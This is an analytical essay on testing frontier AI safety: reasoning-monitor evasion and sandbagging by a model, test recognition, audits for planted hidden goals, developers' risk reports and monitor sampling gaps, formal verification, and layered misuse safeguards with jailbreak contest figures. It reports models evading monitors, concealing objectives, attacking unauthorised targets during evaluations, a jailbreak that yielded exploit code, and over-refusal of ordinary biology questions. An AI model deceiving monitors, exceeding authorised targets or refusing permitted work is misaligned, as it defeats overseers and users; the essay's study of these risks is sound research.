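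GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, makes that assumption less safe. OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers told the model to do so. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model sometimes avoided detection in these tests by deliberately underperforming. Forkast reports, second-hand, that Astra's ability to control what appears in its reasoning was 60.9 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol at the same length of text. It also reports, second-hand, that a monitor that read only the reasoning caught under 11 percent of cases when researchers prompted Astra to evade oversight.

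If a monitor catches 11 percent of misaligned models, a clean result lowers a 5 percent probability that a model is misaligned only to about 4.5 percent. This calculation applies to a model that tries to evade the monitor as hard as Astra did when instructed to, and OpenAI has not reported Astra doing so unprompted. The company also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. These points matter, but the finding about hidden messages relies partly on the monitors whose reliability is in question.

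Part of the concern is about Astra's use of recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. Fortune (2026) reports that some of Astra's reasoning steps therefore never appear in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that press coverage of the technique had caused undue alarm. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, who also works at OpenAI, as being "deeply worried" about the trend, because monitoring of reasoning is a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy and has no good substitute.

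After OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did, which is Astra's most impressive safety result. The test caught Sol's bad behaviour, but it is less clear that it would catch a model that is better at recognising tests and controlling its reasoning. Astra's result is probably partly a real improvement, but it is weaker evidence than a zero for Sol would have been.

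### Looking inside the model

A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning, but researchers can look for the suspicion in its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down, so a researcher who read only the text would have missed it.

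Researchers can also find a pattern of activity that accompanies test recognition, suppress it while the model works and see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved the model's earlier results. This method measures the effect of test recognition more directly than counting the model's remarks about being tested, because it compares the same model on the same task with and without the suppression. But researchers may have found only part of the pattern, in which case the model still recognises the test. Suppressing the pattern may also disrupt other things the model does, which could itself increase misaligned behaviour.

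Blind audits are a more direct way to estimate d. One group plants a fault in a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic scorer used in its training, including by exploiting the scorer's errors, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden goal, and all three could examine the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

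Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from only four teams and one model, and it can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The training data may also have helped more than it would in a real case, because someone who plants a goal leaves material about it behind, while a goal that emerges by accident might leave nothing so easy to search for. Outsiders who test commercial models usually have the same kind of access as the fourth team, which failed.

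*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) replaced the human teams with an automated auditor and the single model with 56. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours and would not admit to it when asked. The auditor did best with tools that only needed to exchange messages with the model, such as other AI models that wrote varied prompts for it, which complicates the case for looking inside models. Some tools that worked well on their own helped much less once the auditor had to decide how to use them. Success also varied greatly with how the behaviour had been trained in. It is therefore risky to assume that a catch rate for planted faults applies to natural ones, because nobody knows which training method, if any, resembles the way a real fault would develop.

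Anthropic also ran a planted-misalignment exercise for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, takes it as confirmation that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all the evaluations if it settled on them during training without anyone noticing. He was still confident that Mythos Preview was what Anthropic thought it was. These views are compatible because he thought the model was unlikely to have such a strategy, and he based that judgement on something other than its passing the evaluations.

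### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about this problem than other developers, and its reports show how a company can try to draw a conclusion from imperfect tests. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

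The April report asks whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. For the question about attempts, it relies partly on a continuity argument:

1. Earlier models were too bad at hiding things to conceal a coherent harmful goal through months of heavy use.
2. If they had had such a goal, people would have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any, so the earlier models probably had no such goal.
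4. Anthropic made the new model in broadly the same way, so it probably has none either.

This argument is a sensible answer to evaluation awareness because it uses earlier models' behaviour in real work, not only in tests. But it depends on the new model being similar to the old ones. Anthropic gave it less weight than before because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier models had been of theirs. The company also drew confidence from experiments in which small changes to its normal training had not readily produced subtle or coherent misalignment, but these used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

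The August report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. It makes eight claims, which Mowshowitz goes through one by one. Most of them depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight on purpose.

| Claim | How it depends on Claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | – |
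| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Partly: the known faults must not be the visible part of something worse |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Heavily: the main evidence is that nobody has seen it |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations is low | Heavily, for the same reason |
| 5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from the faults in Claims 2 and 4 | Heavily: monitors must notice the attempts |
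| 6. It would be somewhat likely to mitigate harm from the misalignment in Claim 3 | Heavily: the misalignment has already escaped notice once |
| 7. The list of ways in which harm could happen is sufficient | Hardly at all |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone plants on purpose is low | Partly: the planted fault must be hard to hide |

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. This matters because the company calculates each risk by multiplying the probability of misalignment, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Covert capabilities would raise both the probability of misalignment and the share of harm that nobody prevents.

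Suppose, using invented numbers, that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1 percent chance of severe hidden misalignment and oversight fails to prevent 10 percent of the harm. The product is 0.1 percent. If Claim 1 is false, clean test results are weaker evidence and monitors catch less, so suppose the figures are 5 and 80 percent, which gives 4 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure of Claim 1 should then put the combined figure at about 0.5 percent, with about four-fifths of it coming from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. With numbers like these, extra evidence for Claims 2 to 6 would achieve much less than extra evidence for Claim 1.

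The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly at tests of covert skills, such as reasoning without writing anything down, keeping secrets in their written reasoning, disguising actions and choosing the right moment to misbehave. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these evaluations and underperform. Google DeepMind's inability case had the same gap. The continuity argument partly answers this objection, since a model that was only fairly good at hiding would probably get caught before its successors became very good at it. That works if ability grows in small steps, which Anthropic itself says did not happen between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The wording of the claim has also softened over the year, as the corresponding heading in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 was "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment".

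Mowshowitz still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. He is more critical of the idea that Anthropic would notice a problem. The company ran an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and it found the three resulting break-ins only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had also gone eleven months with safeguards missing elsewhere.

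Claim 5 is vulnerable to this criticism. Anthropic argues that a model trying to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that its monitors would catch at least one attempt. But according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitors sample only 25 percent of potentially impactful actions in the most common programming set-ups and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involves tools. At 25 percent, the chance of sampling at least one of ten attempts is 94 percent, but at 0.2 percent it takes about 1,150 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of catching one, even if the monitor never makes a mistake. The recent cyber incidents, also according to the blog, all happened where the sampling rate was 0.2 percent.

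Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cited those incidents when it raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The most important was an AISI evaluation in late July, in which researchers had removed the usual safeguards and given the models internet access. Models took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in ten of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published.

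Anthropic maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and said it had chosen "low" out of caution, because its uncertainty had increased. That was reasonable, and more honest than leaving the rating unchanged, but it means the rating did not follow from the eight claims. The incidents plainly bear on Claim 2, since they are a known form of misalignment whose cause Anthropic had not yet been able to examine, so a reader would expect the argument for that claim to change.

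Mowshowitz agrees that "low" is the lowest rating the evidence supports, and leans towards "medium". One of his reasons is that Claim 8 rates the risk from planted misalignment as low rather than very low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He also doubts that the distinction between Claims 3 and 4 is very reassuring, because the "particular situation" in which a model misbehaves could be any situation that it confidently classifies as not a test.

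METR, which reviewed the earlier report on Opus 4.6, agreed with the "very low" assessment but found several of the supporting claims weak. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misalignment might also develop after release and spread between copies of a model, for example through a memory they share. No test before release could detect that, even if the model never recognised that it was being tested. According to Redwood, the Mythos report is the only company report to have explicitly discussed this risk for a particular release.

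These disagreements are hard to settle because "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Anthropic and Mowshowitz could agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still label it differently.

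## What mathematical proof can guarantee

A test covers only the inputs that testers try, and a model that detects the test may behave differently elsewhere. A mathematical proof can avoid both problems. It covers every input in a stated range, and it is based on how the system works, so it holds whether or not the system detects that it is being checked. Formal verification is the practice of proving such things about computer systems. It needs an exact description of the system, a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do) and a proof that the system meets the specification.

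### A proof about a very small network

Suppose a tiny neural network helps to keep a car in its lane. Its input x is the car's position, from 0 at the left edge of the lane to 1 at the right edge. Its output is how hard to steer back towards the middle. Between the two are two units, A and B, which replace any negative result with zero:

A = max(0, 2x − 1)

B = max(0, 1 − 2x)

output = A + B

The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5, since harder steering might make the car skid. A verifier, which is a program that looks for such proofs, works with ranges instead of single positions. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so A lies between 0 and 1, and B does too. The output is therefore at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

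The limit is too high because it allows A and B to reach 1 together, but A reaches 1 only at the right edge and B only at the left. The verifier can fix this by splitting the lane in half. In the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so A is zero and the output is at most 1. In the right half, B is zero and the output is also at most 1. The output therefore cannot exceed 1 at any position, including the infinitely many that testing would leave unchecked.

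The best verifiers do something similar on a larger scale. They compute limits, split the problem where the limits are too loose, and compute them again. Each unit that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2^300 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Methods for tightening the limits avoid most of the splitting, but the remaining cases can still be too many to check.

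### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results that give a fair idea of the network sizes and properties involved.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays within its safety limits from every allowed state |
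| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Everything in a region around a sentence gets the same label |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Small sensor errors do not throw the estimate far off |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to between one and all of the pixel values do not change the label |

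The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This figure doesn't measure the share of real problems that verifiers can solve, because the competitors vote on which sets of problems go into the main track. Their votes could raise the figure, but some of the people who set the problems removed the easy ones, which could lower it.

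A separate experiment in the report tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems involving six image classifiers trained specially to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The verifier ran out of time on 5 percent of the problems overall, and on 14 percent of those for one network. That network labelled 85 percent of the test images correctly, but the verifier could prove only 60 percent both correctly labelled and safe from small changes.

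Frontier language models are far larger than any of these networks. They are also transformers, a design that is hard to verify. The people who proposed the competition's vision transformers deliberately shrank them to two or three layers, and these models labelled only about 60 percent of images correctly. The number of inputs matters as well as size, and a large network with five inputs can be easier to verify than a small one with thousands. Language models are hard to verify on both counts, because they are large and their input can be any text.

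The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and a tool with a last-minute bug did so 955 times. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof can be wrong about inputs very close to the limit. The organisers hope to eventually require every verifier to produce a proof that another program can check.

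More importantly, these properties leave things out. The sentence classifier is the competition's closest equivalent to a chatbot's filter. Its designers reworded each sentence in many ways, turned the rewordings into lists of numbers and drew a box around them. The verifier then tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. This specification is precise, but a rewording that the designers did not think of may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the separate model that turns sentences into numbers.

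### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using three components to prove claims about how AI systems affect the world. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system took a given action. A safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is correct.

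One of their examples is an AI system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory machine should make. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens. Whether a sequence is dangerous depends on biology, so the verifier needs a world model that relates molecular structures to disease. Without one, the verifier could prove only facts about the system's inputs and outputs, like those proved in the competition.

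A guarantee can be weaker than a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety they would provide.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee with a number attached |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard sets to randomly varied ones |
| 4–5 | Automated attacks, which at level 5 also use the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
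| 8 | A search that also shows how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | A reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Nearly all the evidence developers publish about frontier models is at level 5 or below.

World models and specifications are also ranked by level. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have audited or that follow from the laws of physics. At the highest level, the proof holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed. Specifications range from none to one that captures everything people might want in all contexts. The guarantee can be no stronger than its weakest part, so a level 10 proof about a simulator that nobody understands would guarantee little.

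The paper calculates that if the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability for 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. If ε is one in a million, it is 99.9 percent. But someone has to establish ε, and if they do it by observation, the 3/n rule applies again. They would need three million independent observations without an error to be 95 percent confident that ε is at most one in a million. The proof moves the statistical problem from the AI system to the world model, which helps if the world model is simpler or already well understood.

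### What became of the plan

The largest attempt to put this into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the proposal, and should finish at the end of 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

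ARIA has largely abandoned that aim. In November 2025 it explained that it had dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems, because it expected general progress in AI to supply many of the same abilities (ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also acknowledged in the new plan that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has also cancelled a planned second round of projects in areas such as energy and supply chains, and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Nora Ammann now runs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser.

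ARIA still describes its mission as building mathematical assurance for AI, but its programme has moved from proving that AI systems are safe towards using AI to prove that other software is safe. It changed course because AI advanced quickly and the political prospects looked worse, so the change is not evidence that the mathematics fails. But it suggests that even the strongest believers in guaranteed safe AI don't expect it to govern the release of frontier models soon.

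### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics think it is impossible to prove AI systems safe, and they usually cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

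The reason is fairly simple. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never prints a forbidden message". Take any program P and build a new program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, prints the forbidden message. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that. (This is the halting problem.)

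Some people conclude a great deal from this. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that verifiably safe general AI is permanently out of reach, because generality and lasting certification conflict under the laws of computation.

The theorem supports much less than that, because it rules out only a procedure that works for every program, and a developer needs a proof about one. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program finishes, but it is easy to see that a program that counts to ten and stops will finish. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also use Rice's theorem but reach the opposite conclusion from Gumbau Mezquita. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve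 those properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

If a fixed neural network takes inputs that are L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle check them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, since a message of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^8,000 possibilities. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though it may be intractable.

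Verification that needs this much computation is impossible in practice for today's frontier models, but engineers can reduce the computation needed by designing systems that are easier to verify. The image classifiers in the competition report show that this is possible and that it lowers accuracy. A network trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value labelled 84 percent of images correctly, while the same design trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57 percent correctly.

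Other impossibility results also concern universal procedures. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that any fixed verifier that never wrongly approves a system must fail to approve some complicated systems that are compliant. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. This is a loss, since a cautious verifier will reject useful systems, but it doesn't make the approved ones less safe. Hasan suggests attaching a proof to each case.

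Agents are harder to verify than language models alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a language model on its own does a limited amount of computation for each word, but a model with external memory can in principle compute anything a computer can. Rice's theorem then applies to agents in general. Melo and colleagues had noticed the same problem with models that run in a loop, and they propose forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Limits on time and memory make the question decidable again, but even one megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 possible states.

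Agents may also change themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. But a developer could refuse every modification that comes without a proof that it is safe. This policy has serious practical drawbacks, since it would block some harmless improvements and commercial pressure might make it unpopular.

### "Causes no serious harm"

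Specifying what counts as harm is a bigger problem than Rice's theorem. Melo and colleagues describe an easy way to build a provably safe system: run the model, have a second program judge whether the output is harmful, and replace any output it flags with something harmless. The proof takes one line, and all the difficulty is in writing a judging program that correctly recognises harm.

Nobody knows how to write that program. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who receives it, what they do next and many other facts about the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

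A developer can specify a measurable substitute for harm, such as whether the answer contains any of a list of dangerous instructions. This may work well until an attacker, or a capable model under pressure to be helpful, finds answers that meet the specification and still cause harm. Learning the specification from human judgements doesn't avoid this problem, because many different specifications fit the same judgements and the learned one is usually another neural network that nobody can interpret.

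Even with a good specification, a proof applies to a model of the world, which differs from the real one. People have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Adding the laws of physics to the model would not close this gap, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to discover by observation.

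Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is right, and a good safety case has the same advantage. They also argue that if an AI system can understand the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because the system's understanding may be encoded in billions of numbers that people can't interpret, and the proposal needs a model that people can audit. The verifier also has to account for every plan, while the system needs only one that works.

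Human behaviour is especially hard to model. The proposal is to define a set of possible human reactions and prove that the system is safe for each. This is sensible for a self-driving car, because there is a limit to how fast pedestrians can move. For a chatbot, a set wide enough to include everyone would contain people who misuse almost any advice, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every response.

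### Where proof can help

The proposal's supporters have three main answers to these objections, and each works for some systems. One is to stick to narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These specifications are short and fairly uncontroversial. A whole system is also sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define "pedestrian" mathematically for a camera, but "the car does not hit anything" is much easier to define. The approach works when people can list or measure what they want to prevent, but a synthesiser that blocks every listed pathogen may still make one that isn't on the list.

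Another approach is to verify the software around the model rather than the model itself. Ammann cites an American military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Similar software could guarantee that an AI agent reaches the internet only through a checkpoint. This is probably the most useful role for proof with frontier models, because the guarantee does not depend on the model's goals or on whether it can detect a test. But isolation has failed in practice because people configured it wrongly, and a proof rules out such mistakes only if it covers the configuration. The proof also cannot show that what passes through the checkpoint is harmless.

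Formal verification has always needed a great deal of skilled labour, and the effort has grown steeply with the size of the system. The most promising answer is to have AI write the proofs. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker that rejects wrong proofs, so people can use a proof from an AI system they do not trust at all.

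Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 problems and does not appear in the list of tools with incorrect results. Its developers produced it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. This is evidence that AI can write good verification software, but anyone who relies on one of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs still has to trust the program, unless it also produces something that an independent checker can confirm.

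If proofs became easy to produce, the specification would also matter more. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs get easier to produce, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people examine them. If AI systems also write the specifications and nobody reads them carefully, a correct proof may guarantee something that nobody wanted.

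For the weapons filter in the earlier safety case, proof could therefore support the claim that users can reach the model only through the filter, because this is a property of software that engineers know how to specify. They have no such specification for the claim that the filter stops almost all harmful requests, so the developer still has to test the filter against people who are trying to get past it.

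## How safeguards against misuse are tested

The weapons filter is only one of several safeguards around a commercial model. Tracing one dangerous request, such as a question about the laboratory step that a would-be attacker is missing, shows what testers have to examine.

### What each layer can see

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. It can block a question that is openly about weapons, but it can't take the model's reply into account.

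If the request gets through, the model may refuse it because of its training. The model can consider the whole conversation, but refusal is the easiest layer to bypass. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that widely known universal jailbreaks bypass the refusals of most current models. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field, so the attacker doesn't need a new technique for each question.

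An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. In the first version of Anthropic's system (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025), this classifier did not read the question, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together.

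These layers work on one conversation at a time. Staff or software that review the logs later can compare conversations, and may notice that one account has collected the parts of a dangerous procedure over several weeks, but by then the user already has the answers. Anthropic gave this kind of monitoring less priority because it had not found the results "actionable enough". False alarms may be part of the reason. If one request in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches it but also flags one harmless request in 2,000, a reviewer would see about 500 false alarms for every real case.

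Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. According to WDBO, the report describes unnamed people attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. Such a report can only include attempts that somebody noticed.

With account controls, a developer can check users' identities, ban those who keep sending suspicious requests, and let vetted researchers use the model without classifiers. In February, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 of these exemptions. A few hundred other users also had them, not counting government users with security clearance. Anyone who stole an exempt user's credentials would bypass the classifiers, although Anthropic monitors how these customers use the model and searches for leaked credentials.

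### What red teams have found

Government testers at first found safeguards easy to bypass. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites a joint American and British test from October 2024 as evidence that models of the time were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes a similar finding from UK AISI, which had by then published tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

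The best public figures on newer safeguards come from Anthropic's contests. Participants try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an automatic grader compares each answer with an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak high-risk if, on more than five of the eight questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's. They tested four systems, the last of which begins with a probe, a small calculation on the guarded model's internal activity.

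| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap exchange classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

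The last system also needs only 3.5 percent as much extra computing power as the first, and developers are more likely to keep a safeguard switched on when it needs less.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. The first and last systems together produced 14 high-risk jailbreaks. If the two systems were equally robust and those 14 jailbreaks were distributed at random among the attempts, the last system would have had one or none about 15 percent of the time. Also, attempts by the same person are not independent, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

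Hours of effort are easier to interpret than numbers of attempts. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the last system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Against the first system, participants found four jailbreaks that got it to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each.

But these hours depend heavily on who is trying. No participant in the contest found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions for the third system in the table. According to a footnote, experts outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for the last system, but that finding comes from the same kind of contest.

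A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. One kind of attack the researchers examined cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32 percent. An attacker who gets past the safeguards this way may receive wrong instructions without realising it. The researchers point out that the gap between the two results suggests other attacks could reduce the model's abilities less.

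Anthropic also runs an ongoing contest that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. The company had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found by contestants and other red teams, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

### When layers fail together

Suppose a developer uses three layers of safeguards, and each misses 10 percent of dangerous requests. If the layers fail independently, all three will miss 0.1 percent of dangerous requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

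Now suppose that half of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a disguise that none of the layers detects. All three then miss the same 5 percent of requests. The other misses, if independent, add only about 0.01 percent, so the total is still about 5 percent, or 50 times the first figure. A fourth layer that missed the same 5 percent would hardly reduce the total. Attackers make this worse because they can search for requests that all the layers miss and keep using them.

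There is little public evidence about which calculation is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues compared how three classifiers (two separate language models and a probe) scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The two language models agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. The probe therefore seems to add something that a second language model does not.

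This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of attacks gets past every layer. The researchers trained the probe and the classifiers on examples from the same source, so all of them may miss the same kinds of attack. The comparison also used recorded jailbreaks, so it didn't test what happens when an attacker adapts to the combined system.

Some layers depend on each other by design. If a developer bans accounts after its classifiers flag several requests, a jailbreak that the classifiers miss also avoids the ban. Identity checks probably fail more independently of the classifiers, since skill at disguising a request doesn't help someone obtain a false identity.

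Developers could measure the overlap by running the same attacks against each layer with the others switched off, then reporting how many attacks beat one layer, two layers or all of them. Tests of individual safeguards, as well as tests of the whole system, count as evidence under the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

### The cost of blocking too much

Developers can catch more dangerous requests if they accept blocking more harmless ones. The original Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, which limited their usefulness. Anthropic accepted a much higher rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous* (2026), the company reported false alarms in under 5 percent of test sessions and said outside teams had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a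 universal jailbreak.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and by 30 June it had lifted the controls on both models.

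This jailbreak was narrow, so it did not contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal one. The company also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave attackers little new capability. But developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

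Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also wrongly flags more requests during routine programming.

Safeguards have restricted legitimate use even more in biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these diversions by about 85 percent in testing, mainly for everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which makes it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

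Useful and dangerous research can look the same. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier may not be able to distinguish a chemist doing similar work from someone who wants the toxin.

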